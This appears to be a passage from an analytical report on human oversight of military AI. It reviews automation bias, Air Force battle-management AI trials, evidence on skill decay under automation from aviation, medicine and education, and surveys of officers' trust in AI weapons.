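An officer may also accept that the software has correctly identified a militant and still refuse the strike because a family lives next door. If officers reject the same recommendation equally often when it comes from a human analyst, they are objecting to the strike itself rather than to the algorithm.

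Explanations are not a sure remedy either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An explanation that persuades officers to accept 20 more recommendations in every hundred helps only if most of those 20 are right.

### Why people check a reliable machine less

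People may make fewer mistakes overall with a more accurate machine, but they can become worse at noticing the mistakes it still makes. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

People follow wrong advice partly because checking a reliable machine almost never turns up a mistake. Suppose a sailor needs ten seconds to check each label the computer assigns, and always recognises a wrong one. If one label in ten is wrong, the sailor finds a mistake every 100 seconds on average. At one in a thousand, finding a mistake takes nearly three hours of checking, and a sailor with other work to do will eventually stop looking.

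*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies showing that people cannot watch effectively for a rare signal for hours. It adds that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have observed such complacency in experts as well as novices. In one study it describes, people caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

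The figures in the next table are invented, but they show how over-reliance can grow while the total number of mistakes falls.

| Machine errors in 100,000 tracks | Share the operator catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 700 |
| 100 | 5% | 95 |

The operator in the bottom row is the most complacent and belongs to the safest team, but changes the outcome for only five tracks in 100,000. The machine therefore makes nearly all the decisions, even if a person approves every one. This becomes dangerous when conditions change. If an enemy learns to imitate friendly aircraft and the machine's errors rise to 10,000, an operator who still catches 5 per cent of them will let 9,500 through. The operator in the top row, who has an inferior machine, would let through 2,000.

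*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which the automation's reliability changed during the session. Its initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not follow the later changes, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance. In combat, feedback on an identification may come late or not at all.

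More reliable automation does not lead to over-reliance in every experiment. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted the more reliable system more and decided faster with it, but they rejected its wrong advice as often as the less reliable system's. The effect therefore seems to depend on the task and the experiment's design, perhaps including how easily people can check the advice.

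People also need a chance to learn how reliable a machine is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that an aid's reliability influenced performance less when reliable and unreliable aids were mixed at random than when they came in separate blocks. With mixed aids, the accuracy of the individual cue mattered more. The West Point cadets were in a similar position. They saw advisers of every kind in random order, and nobody told them during the ten trials whether the advice had been right, so they had no time to become complacent. A crew that has watched a good system work for six months might follow its wrong advice much more often than 8 per cent of the time.

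The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which cadets follow wrong advice, because every AI trial included a recommendation. It did not measure errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine gives no alert. Errors of omission could be just as deadly in air defence, for example if software removes a slow drone from the screen as clutter and nobody looks for it.

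Fatigue is another gap, partly filled by *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection. It found that tired participants relied on automatic cues about as sensibly as alert ones, and detected targets equally well with them. But alert participants did no better with the cues than without them. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying if a commander treats an operator's confidence as evidence.

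### The US Air Force's battle-management trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing AI tools with serving battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. In each two-week trial, called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies and a military team build tools while crews try them in simulated battles. These trials are closer to real work than the tests using aircraft pictures, but they are meant to develop software, and the Air Force has published only summary results.

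In the first trial, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools sped up decision-making seven-fold and tripled the number of valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error". Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the run with AI came second, and running half the crews in the opposite order would have shown how much.

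The second trial, in July 2025, involved choosing weapons for targets. Major General Robert Claude said human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and a hurried officer could easily overlook one.

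The official results of that trial are more favourable. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* states that the software was about as accurate as people. But in one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though developers believed a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at five seconds each would take an officer more than eight hours, so in practice crews would look at the top of the list, and the software's ranking would determine which options they considered.

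Some wargame participants lacked the knowledge to judge the options they saw. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who was glad that software suggested satellites or ships he would not have thought of, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. An operator in that position is less able to spot a bad option among the added ones.

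*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official Air Force account, reports that in the third trial, in September 2025, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48 per cent were viable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

That is an achievement for the software, but the comparison put the people at a disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the organisers had deliberately given crews unfamiliar problems under stress, with about 20 pages of new material to absorb. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read it. The 97 per cent figure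 is also for the best of several tools, and an average for all of them would be a better guide to what a military might buy. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

In Henley's account, operators came to trust the AI more as the trial went on. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Her trust may have been well placed, but the published accounts do not include the figures needed to tell. The Air Force would have to report how often crews accepted plans that were not viable and how often they repaired them.

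In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. One identified possible actions, another matched weapons to them and a third built complete plans. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Linking tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and depends on the one before it, all three are right 91 per cent of the time. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, all three are right 73 per cent of the time.

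The Air Force was still analysing the results when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported on the trial, and Ohlund would describe only early trends in speed and in the number of options. Henley's official account of the next trial, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, says the tools can free operators' attention but also gives no error rates.

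All these trials involved planning and choosing weapons, and participants had minutes to decide. No public trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put serving air-defence crews in a simulator, mixed wrong identifications with right ones, and reported how many of the wrong ones the crews caught.

### How much of the decision the advice determines

Unlike combat records, the aircraft experiments show what a person would have decided without the machine. Participants answered before they saw the advice, so researchers can tell exactly when it changed their minds. This directly measures the transfer of a single decision from person to machine. It covers good advice as well as bad, because an operator who always switches to the machine's answer has handed over the decision even if the machine is always right.

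But in many real systems the label is already on the screen when the operator first looks at the track, so the operator may never form an independent opinion. Someone who has just committed to an answer is probably harder to sway, so the experiments may underestimate how much a machine influences operators in service. Testers could check by showing half the participants the advice before they answer. If this made a large difference, a military could require operators to record their own judgement before seeing the computer's label, at least when there are seconds to spare.

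These experiments don't show whether operators lose skill. The West Point session lasted a median of 12 minutes, and the aircraft task was new to the participants, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. How often people follow bad advice doesn't measure lost skill either, because a cadet who accepts a wrong label might identify the next aircraft correctly without help, and a veteran who rejects every recommendation might have become poor at the task. The Air Force trials lasted longer and included work without AI, but the published accounts describe that work as a baseline for comparison with the tools. Detecting a decline would require crews to repeat the unaided work after months of using the tools.

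## Studies of skill loss under automation

Researchers have tested airline pilots, doctors, programmers and students with the automation switched off, but apparently not military operators. No public study seems to have tested how well air-defence crews, radar and sonar operators, navigators or cyber analysts did a task by hand both before and after their service automated it. The claim that automated defence deskills its crews therefore depends on theory, civilian studies and research into ordinary forgetting.

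### How automation could weaken operators

Much of the theory comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about the control rooms of industrial plants. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators, including taking over when something goes wrong, which needs more skill than normal running. But the machine now does the routine work on which operators used to practise. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

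Suppose a sailor identifies 200 tracks by hand on each watch. If a computer takes over the 195 easy ones and leaves the sailor the five it cannot classify, the sailor gets a fortieth of the practice, all of it on hard cases.

Lack of practice is the most direct way to lose a skill. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only been monitoring an automated process may perform like a novice again. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

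Operators who only monitor may also lose track of what is happening. In the plants Bainbridge described, some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do this. Endsley and Kiris tested whether monitoring reduces awareness by automating a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules) and then making the software fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working, and the researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively to passively processing information.

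An operator who has lost track of a situation, unlike one who has lost a skill, may need only a few minutes with the screen to recover. Testers could distinguish the two problems by letting operators study the screen for ten minutes before switching the automation off. In an attack that leaves one minute to respond, however, either problem could lead to the same mistake.

The fading attention described earlier can also look like lost skill. Bainbridge wrote that it sets in after about half an hour, and that making operators keep a log does not solve the problem because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

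Newcomers may never learn the manual task. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were "riding on" skills from their years of manual work, which later operators would not have. If a quarter of a crew leaves each year and recruits learn only to supervise, the share of the crew who ever learned the manual task falls to 56 per cent after two years and 24 per cent after five. A test soon after automation would therefore miss much of the eventual loss.

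### How fast unused skills fade

Researchers have studied forgetting for much longer than they have studied automation. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 comparisons of performance just after training with performance after a period without practice. It measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary between people. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person does worse than about 84 per cent of people did just after training.

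| Time without practice | Comparisons | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

People presumably don't forget more in two weeks than in three months. The rows cover different tasks and different people, so the table is a poor guide to how quickly any one skill fades. The article's abstract gives a loss of 1.4 after more than a year, but its results table gives 1.27, from only three comparisons. A loss of 1.4 means that the average person did worse than about 92 per cent of people had done just after training. The article wrongly describes it as a drop to less than 92 per cent of earlier performance, which would be a much smaller decline.

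Losses varied by type of task, averaging 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones, and 1.00 for tasks scored on accuracy and 0.32 for those scored on speed. Identifying a track is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters a great deal, so these averages suggest that the skill is at risk, although 88 per cent of the data came from laboratories.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on much more evidence, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice, and half the speed they gained after about 13 months. A sailor whose test score rose from 50% to 90% in training would therefore fall back to about 70% after 6.5 months. These figures are for procedures with a physical component, so pure judgement may fade at a different rate.

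In these studies people stopped doing the task altogether, whereas an operator who supervises a machine still sees the tracks and labels every day, which might preserve some of the skill. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that flaws in design, measurement and analysis have prevented a definitive answer on how much skill people retain, including in military work. One difficulty is that people relearn during the test. A crew that gets the first two tracks wrong and the next eight right scores 80 per cent, but in a real attack the first two might be the ones that matter.

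### Pilots who could still fly but lost their place

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft whose computers follow the route.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. On the way to the airport, without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed from an assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four of 48 on autopilot. Only two of the 16 said they practised flying without these aids at least sometimes. The pilots had more trouble when climbing away from an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

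The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight computer or its map. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally did for them.

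The experimenters also introduced instrument faults and disabled the system that would have warned of them. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed it and strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who never checked the other altimeters.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots once. They had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, and no comparison group that had flown without it, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Some loss is likely, since all 16 reported considerable early training in beacon navigation and none had practised it recently. In a 1971 experiment that the paper describes, participants trained until they were proficient, then took tests before and after four months without flying. Their physical control held up, but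 their memory for procedures and their ability to track the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the simulated flights made more navigation errors. Years of letting the computer navigate may have weakened both their attention and their skill, or these pilots may have been less attentive to begin with. A single test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

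### Doctors before and after AI

An endoscopist looking for growths in the bowel, somewhat like a radar or sonar operator, searches a screen for something that is usually absent. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 examinations. In the three months before AI was introduced, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In roughly the next three months, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

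This is a before-and-after comparison, although the data came from centres in a randomised trial. The centres turned AI on or off according to randomly assigned dates, which allows a fair comparison of examinations with and without AI in the later period. But there was no group of centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from the waiting list, so the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out an effect of the heavier workload or of other differences between patients.

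The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3 per cent. This was also below the earlier unaided rate, although the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become so much worse that AI could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the workload may have lowered both rates.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and focused. If so, the problem is closer to complacency than to forgetting, and extra practice might not fix it.

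Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. They followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 examinations. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better at working without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the study did not cover beginners. The editorial also wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

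These two observational studies support different conclusions. A stronger test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres while others waited, and compare unaided detection in the two groups over the same months.

### Randomised trials with students, programmers and others

Several recent trials randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, then tested everyone without it. This design gives much better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many of these trials, including those by Bastani and colleagues, by Barcaui, and by Contractor and Reyes. The table also includes *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) and the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026).

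| Trial | People | Help from AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school pupils, across all groups | A standard chatbot tutor | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same trial | A tutor that gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable loss |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | A coding assistant | 50% on a quiz, against 67% |
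| Liu and colleagues | 585 adults | A chatbot supplied with the answers | 71% of problems solved, against 77% |
| Barcaui | 120 students | Unrestricted use of a chatbot | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | An AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

Shen and Tamkin asked engineers to learn an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code, some of them with an AI assistant. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* describes the AI group's scores as 17 per cent lower, but the gap was 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The AI group was not significantly faster. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the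 better scorers may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious commercial interest in this result.

Liu and colleagues gave some participants an AI to help them solve fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems and the group working alone solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and the AI helped weak participants pass that test. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

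That smaller effect came after a session of about 15 minutes, and participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in that time. The AI group had less practice immediately before the test and may have been less willing to try. The 61 per cent who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst, but they too had chosen how to use the AI.

People may also learn little from work that AI does for them. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. In a later test, 12 students in the AI group could not recall a single line of their code, compared with one in the other group. The AI group had also spent less time on the work, about 16 minutes compared with 24.

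The trials of new material show that people can fail to acquire a skill when AI does the work, but not that experts lose skills they already have. Contractor and Reyes's result also shows that AI help does not always make people worse. Fan concludes that effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and suspects that the outcome depends on how much of the thinking people do themselves.

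### How far the civilian results apply to military crews

Armed forces and the researchers who work for them have studied how people forget skills, though not how automation erodes them. Arthur and colleagues cite an experiment on taking apart and reassembling an M60 machine gun, in which people who kept practising after mastering the task forgot less. Such studies can help a service schedule refresher training, but they do not show how supervising an automatic system affects a crew's skills. Militaries may have relevant simulator scores that they have not published. The study of warfighting skills proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could begin to provide the missing evidence.

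Regular drills are the best reason to expect smaller skill losses in military crews than in the forgetting studies, whose participants had no practice at all. But the benefit depends heavily on whether crews drill with the automation on. Sailors who rehearse one raid a week while the computer labels every track get no practice at identifying tracks by hand, even after 52 exercises a year. Real attacks are often too rare to provide that practice, as they were for the Patriot units that faced nine missile attacks in 2003.

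Air-defence operators do the kind of work the pilots did worst at. They have to keep track of a changing situation, notice when one instrument disagrees with the others and decide what to do next. But pilots have to fly a whole aircraft, whereas a ship's watch team divides the work, so one sailor may catch another's mistake. Operators who search a screen are more like the endoscopists, although endoscopists see real patients every working day and a radar operator may wait years for a real missile.

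Recruits are in a similar position to the engineers learning a new library, but a military can require them to work by hand for months before they use the automatic mode. The fraction experiments are a weaker guide to military crews, because participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, while a crew under attack has a strong reason to keep trying.

Skill loss also matters more when operators have time to use their skills. Bainbridge argued that only a reliable automatic response can deal with failures that develop within seconds, and that without one, engineers should not build a plant if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By the same reasoning, a sailor's manual skill is of little use when a gun has six seconds to stop a missile. Operator skill could be decisive on a ship with four minutes to identify an aircraft, or in a network defence team that has to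 restore its systems over several days without its usual software.

A military could measure the loss of skill directly by testing operators without automation, randomly assigning half of them to regular manual practice and half to automatic operation only, and testing everyone again after six and twelve months. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of d standard deviations, the trial would need roughly 16/d² people in each group. That is 16 people per group for a loss of one standard deviation, 64 for a loss of 0.5 and 400 for a loss of 0.2, the size of the effect in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. If operators work only as crews, each group would need at least that many crews, so a trial at one or two units could miss a moderate decline.

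Such a test has to take place with the automation off. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and that their scores with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. A service that certifies its crews with the computer running could likewise overestimate how well they would do without it.

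### Whether supervising is a skill of its own

Losing an old skill may be acceptable if operators gain a more useful one. Fan writes that schools have long adapted to machines by moving on to higher-order work that the machines could not do. An operator who no longer calculates a target's speed has more time to ask why two sensors disagree. Knowing when software tends to mistake an aircraft for a missile is also a skill, one that crews did not need before the software existed. The US Army began teaching something like it to Patriot operators after 2003.

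AI can also train people. Fan describes a trial with 968 participants in which people practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The strong endoscopists in Okumura and colleagues' study may also have learned from the software, since their unaided detection improved.

Supervising well may depend on being able to do the task. Shen and Tamkin found that AI use impaired people's ability to read and debug code, which are the skills a programmer needs to check an AI's work. The pilots in Casner's study had spent thousands of hours supervising automation, and most still followed a faulty altimeter. Bainbridge argues that operators cannot check every step a fast computer takes and can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable, so they need to know what a correct decision looks like.

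Whether people lose skill may depend on what they do besides using AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggested reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. The researchers' explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to supplement their practice and screen out those who use it to replace practice. Because the study was observational, the elite programmers may also differ in talent or motivation.

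An experiment with recruits could test whether supervision depends on manual skill. One group would learn to identify tracks by hand and then to supervise the computer, while the other would spend the same total time learning only to supervise it. If both groups later caught equal numbers of planted errors, including kinds they had never seen, the case for teaching the manual task would be much weaker. No published military trial appears to have made this comparison.

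### Manual drills, partial automation and rotation

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a system, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. The rate of forgetting roughly indicates how often to drill. If people lose half of their gain in accuracy over 6.5 months at a steady rate, they lose about 8 per cent of it between monthly drills and 23 per cent between quarterly ones, provided each drill fully restores the skill.

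The content of a drill may matter as much as its frequency. Seven of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three failures no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such training may rehearse only a few familiar faults. They also doubt that pilots maintain their skills by steering manually while a display tells them where to steer. A sailor who presses the button by hand but accepts the computer's label may likewise get little practice at identification.

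Another option is to automate less of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels of control between fully manual and fully automatic as a way to keep operators involved. In air defence, the computer might gather the evidence on each track while a sailor decides how to label it. Sailors would keep practising on real tracks, but each track would take longer. The tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial that gave hints was a similar compromise, and pupils who used it did better during practice with no detectable loss afterwards.

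Under rotation, operators would alternate between automatic and manual work. Both groups of endoscopists in effect did this, because the Polish centres switched AI on and off by date and the centre in Okumura's study had it in only half of its rooms. Detection without AI fell at the Polish centres and held steady at Okumura's. Neither study included doctors who always worked with AI, so neither could measure whether alternating protected skill.

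## What officers and officials report

Officers and officials see things that accident reports and experiments miss, such as how hard a headquarters pushes its staff. In surveys, many of them answer the same questions. Essays and interviews give more detail, but they come from people who chose to speak and who often want to defend or attack a programme.

### What changes officers' trust in AI

Lieutenant Colonel Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. They imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against a peer adversary (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine descriptions of such a technology and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. Modern War Institute's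 *Trust But Verify* reports that nearly 100 officers gave good-quality answers, producing more than 800 ratings. In it, Lushenko calls the officers a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

This was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a system at once to find out which of them change people's answers. One officer might read about a ground-based system that strikes targets very precisely with no human involvement, kills about 20 civilians and is also in use in China. The next description would combine the features differently. Lushenko varied nine of them:

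- the platform, the system's purpose, its precision and its autonomy
- the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved and the contribution to the mission
- who regulates the system, and which other country has it

The survey software picked the features at random, so descriptions with full autonomy were otherwise similar, on average, to those without it. Lushenko could therefore attribute a difference in trust to autonomy. The method also produces some odd combinations, such as a communications relay that kills civilians.

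Lushenko reports average trust on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table converts his figures back to the scale the officers used.

| Feature of the system | Average trust, 0 to 1 | Same figure, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Control shared by people and machine | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.7 |
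| US regulation | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 | 2.9 |

The officers leaned towards trust in every row except the last, since the midpoint of their scale is 3, although Lushenko emphasises their scepticism. Civilian deaths affected trust far more than autonomy did. Trust fell by 0.31 between the fewest deaths and the most, and by 0.09 between shared control and full autonomy. The officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI with shared control, so more human control did not always increase their trust.

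The figure for full autonomy is an average across strikes and harmless tasks such as collecting intelligence. For strikes alone, full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12, or about half a point out of five. One officer wanted any strike system to have precision above 95 per cent if no human could be held accountable. Another would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

The nine features did not include the time available to respond. Some officers who dislike full autonomy in general might still accept it for a gun with six seconds to stop a missile, but the survey cannot show how many. Lushenko presents his results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers read about a technology used in battle. The results are therefore probably a better guide to trust in weapons than to trust in software that advises a president.

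Miron and colleagues, cited by Lushenko, surveyed senior British officers and found that they weigh largely the same considerations. But people's views may depend on whether they operate the machine or rely on it. In an earlier American study, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed the soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings.

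### Officers who approve systems they do not trust

Officers' trust in an AI system was about the same whichever country had adopted it. Lushenko had expected them to look more favourably on AI that China or Russia already had, as the pressure claim might suggest. Some officers felt less confident when an adversary had the system, and one reasoned that China might also have developed ways to defeat it.

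An officer can distrust a weapon and still want it, so this does not refute the pressure claim. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) wrote that officers approve AI weapons they do not trust, which he called a serious problem. He later attributed this to military culture. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, he said that senior leaders describe AI as game-changing and necessary to stay deadlier than an adversary, and that officers learn to support it.

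Jake Steckler (2026), a researcher at the institute GovAI, writes that trust will ultimately determine how widely the US military uses AI. Lushenko's account suggests that this may be true of individual users, who can ignore a tool they dislike, but less true of the officers who decide what to adopt. Other motives can outweigh trust. Turunen and Keinonen (2026), in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that military necessity is the main consideration in officers' attitudes to military AI.

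### Cadets and the public

In November 2023 Lushenko gave his survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students as officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentify targets more often, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission.

Officers' stated trust in a system can differ from how they use it. Cadets who say they would accept an error-prone system will not necessarily follow its errors, and the West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. An officer who professes distrust may still approve whatever is on the screen at three in the morning. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

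Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, studied cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They were interested in "minotaur" warfare, in which AI makes the decisions and people carry them out. In the podcast, Lushenko said they had found that cadets "can be trained to trust" such arrangements. Sparrow cautioned that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better or stop noticing what is wrong with it.

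Patriot's history is a reason to side with Sparrow. Before 2003 the US Army trained its crews to trust the system, and they fired on friendly aircraft. A better aim for training is knowing when to question an AI's commands and when to accept them, which the third guest, Adam Henschke, proposed for military education.

Members of the public distinguish between military uses of AI in much the same way as the officers. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six such uses. Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. A gun that fires automatically at missiles is hard to classify as lethal or non-lethal, because it uses force but does not aim at people.

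Rivals also seem to affect public opinion on military AI. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already developing them. Jungherr and his colleagues found that Europeans who distrust Russia were more supportive of military AI. These results suggest that an opponent's AI can make automation easier to defend politically, whether or not it makes human approval too slow in battle.

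### Warnings that staff will stop thinking

CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) describes a Foreign Affairs essay by Emelia Probasco, a former US Navy officer, on how growing use of AI could affect decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. Probasco does not oppose the software, and she also reported how few people a targeting cell needed with Maven.

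A military can lose judgement because its staff stop practising it or because it no longer employs the people who have it. The second danger is greatest when a service cuts posts before the software has saved the expected time. Suppose 40 people spend half their time on tasks that AI does twice as fast. The AI saves ten posts' worth of work, but if checking its output takes up half of that time, only five posts are freed. If the service cuts ten, the remaining 30 people have work for 35, and checking is the easiest part to skip.

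David Guthrie argues in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, that people develop judgement through the "productive struggle" of working on a problem. He worries that when software frames the problem and drafts the options, staff become "validators rather than thinkers". He wants the Australian forces to treat rigorous thinking as force protection, and to train people to look for evidence against what the AI tells them.

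Guthrie's mechanism is plausible and resembles Bainbridge's account of plant operators, but he offers no measurements of Australian staff. He also expects an army that thinks carefully to beat one that decides at machine speed. That may hold for a campaign lasting months, but not for a crew with a minute to identify an aircraft.

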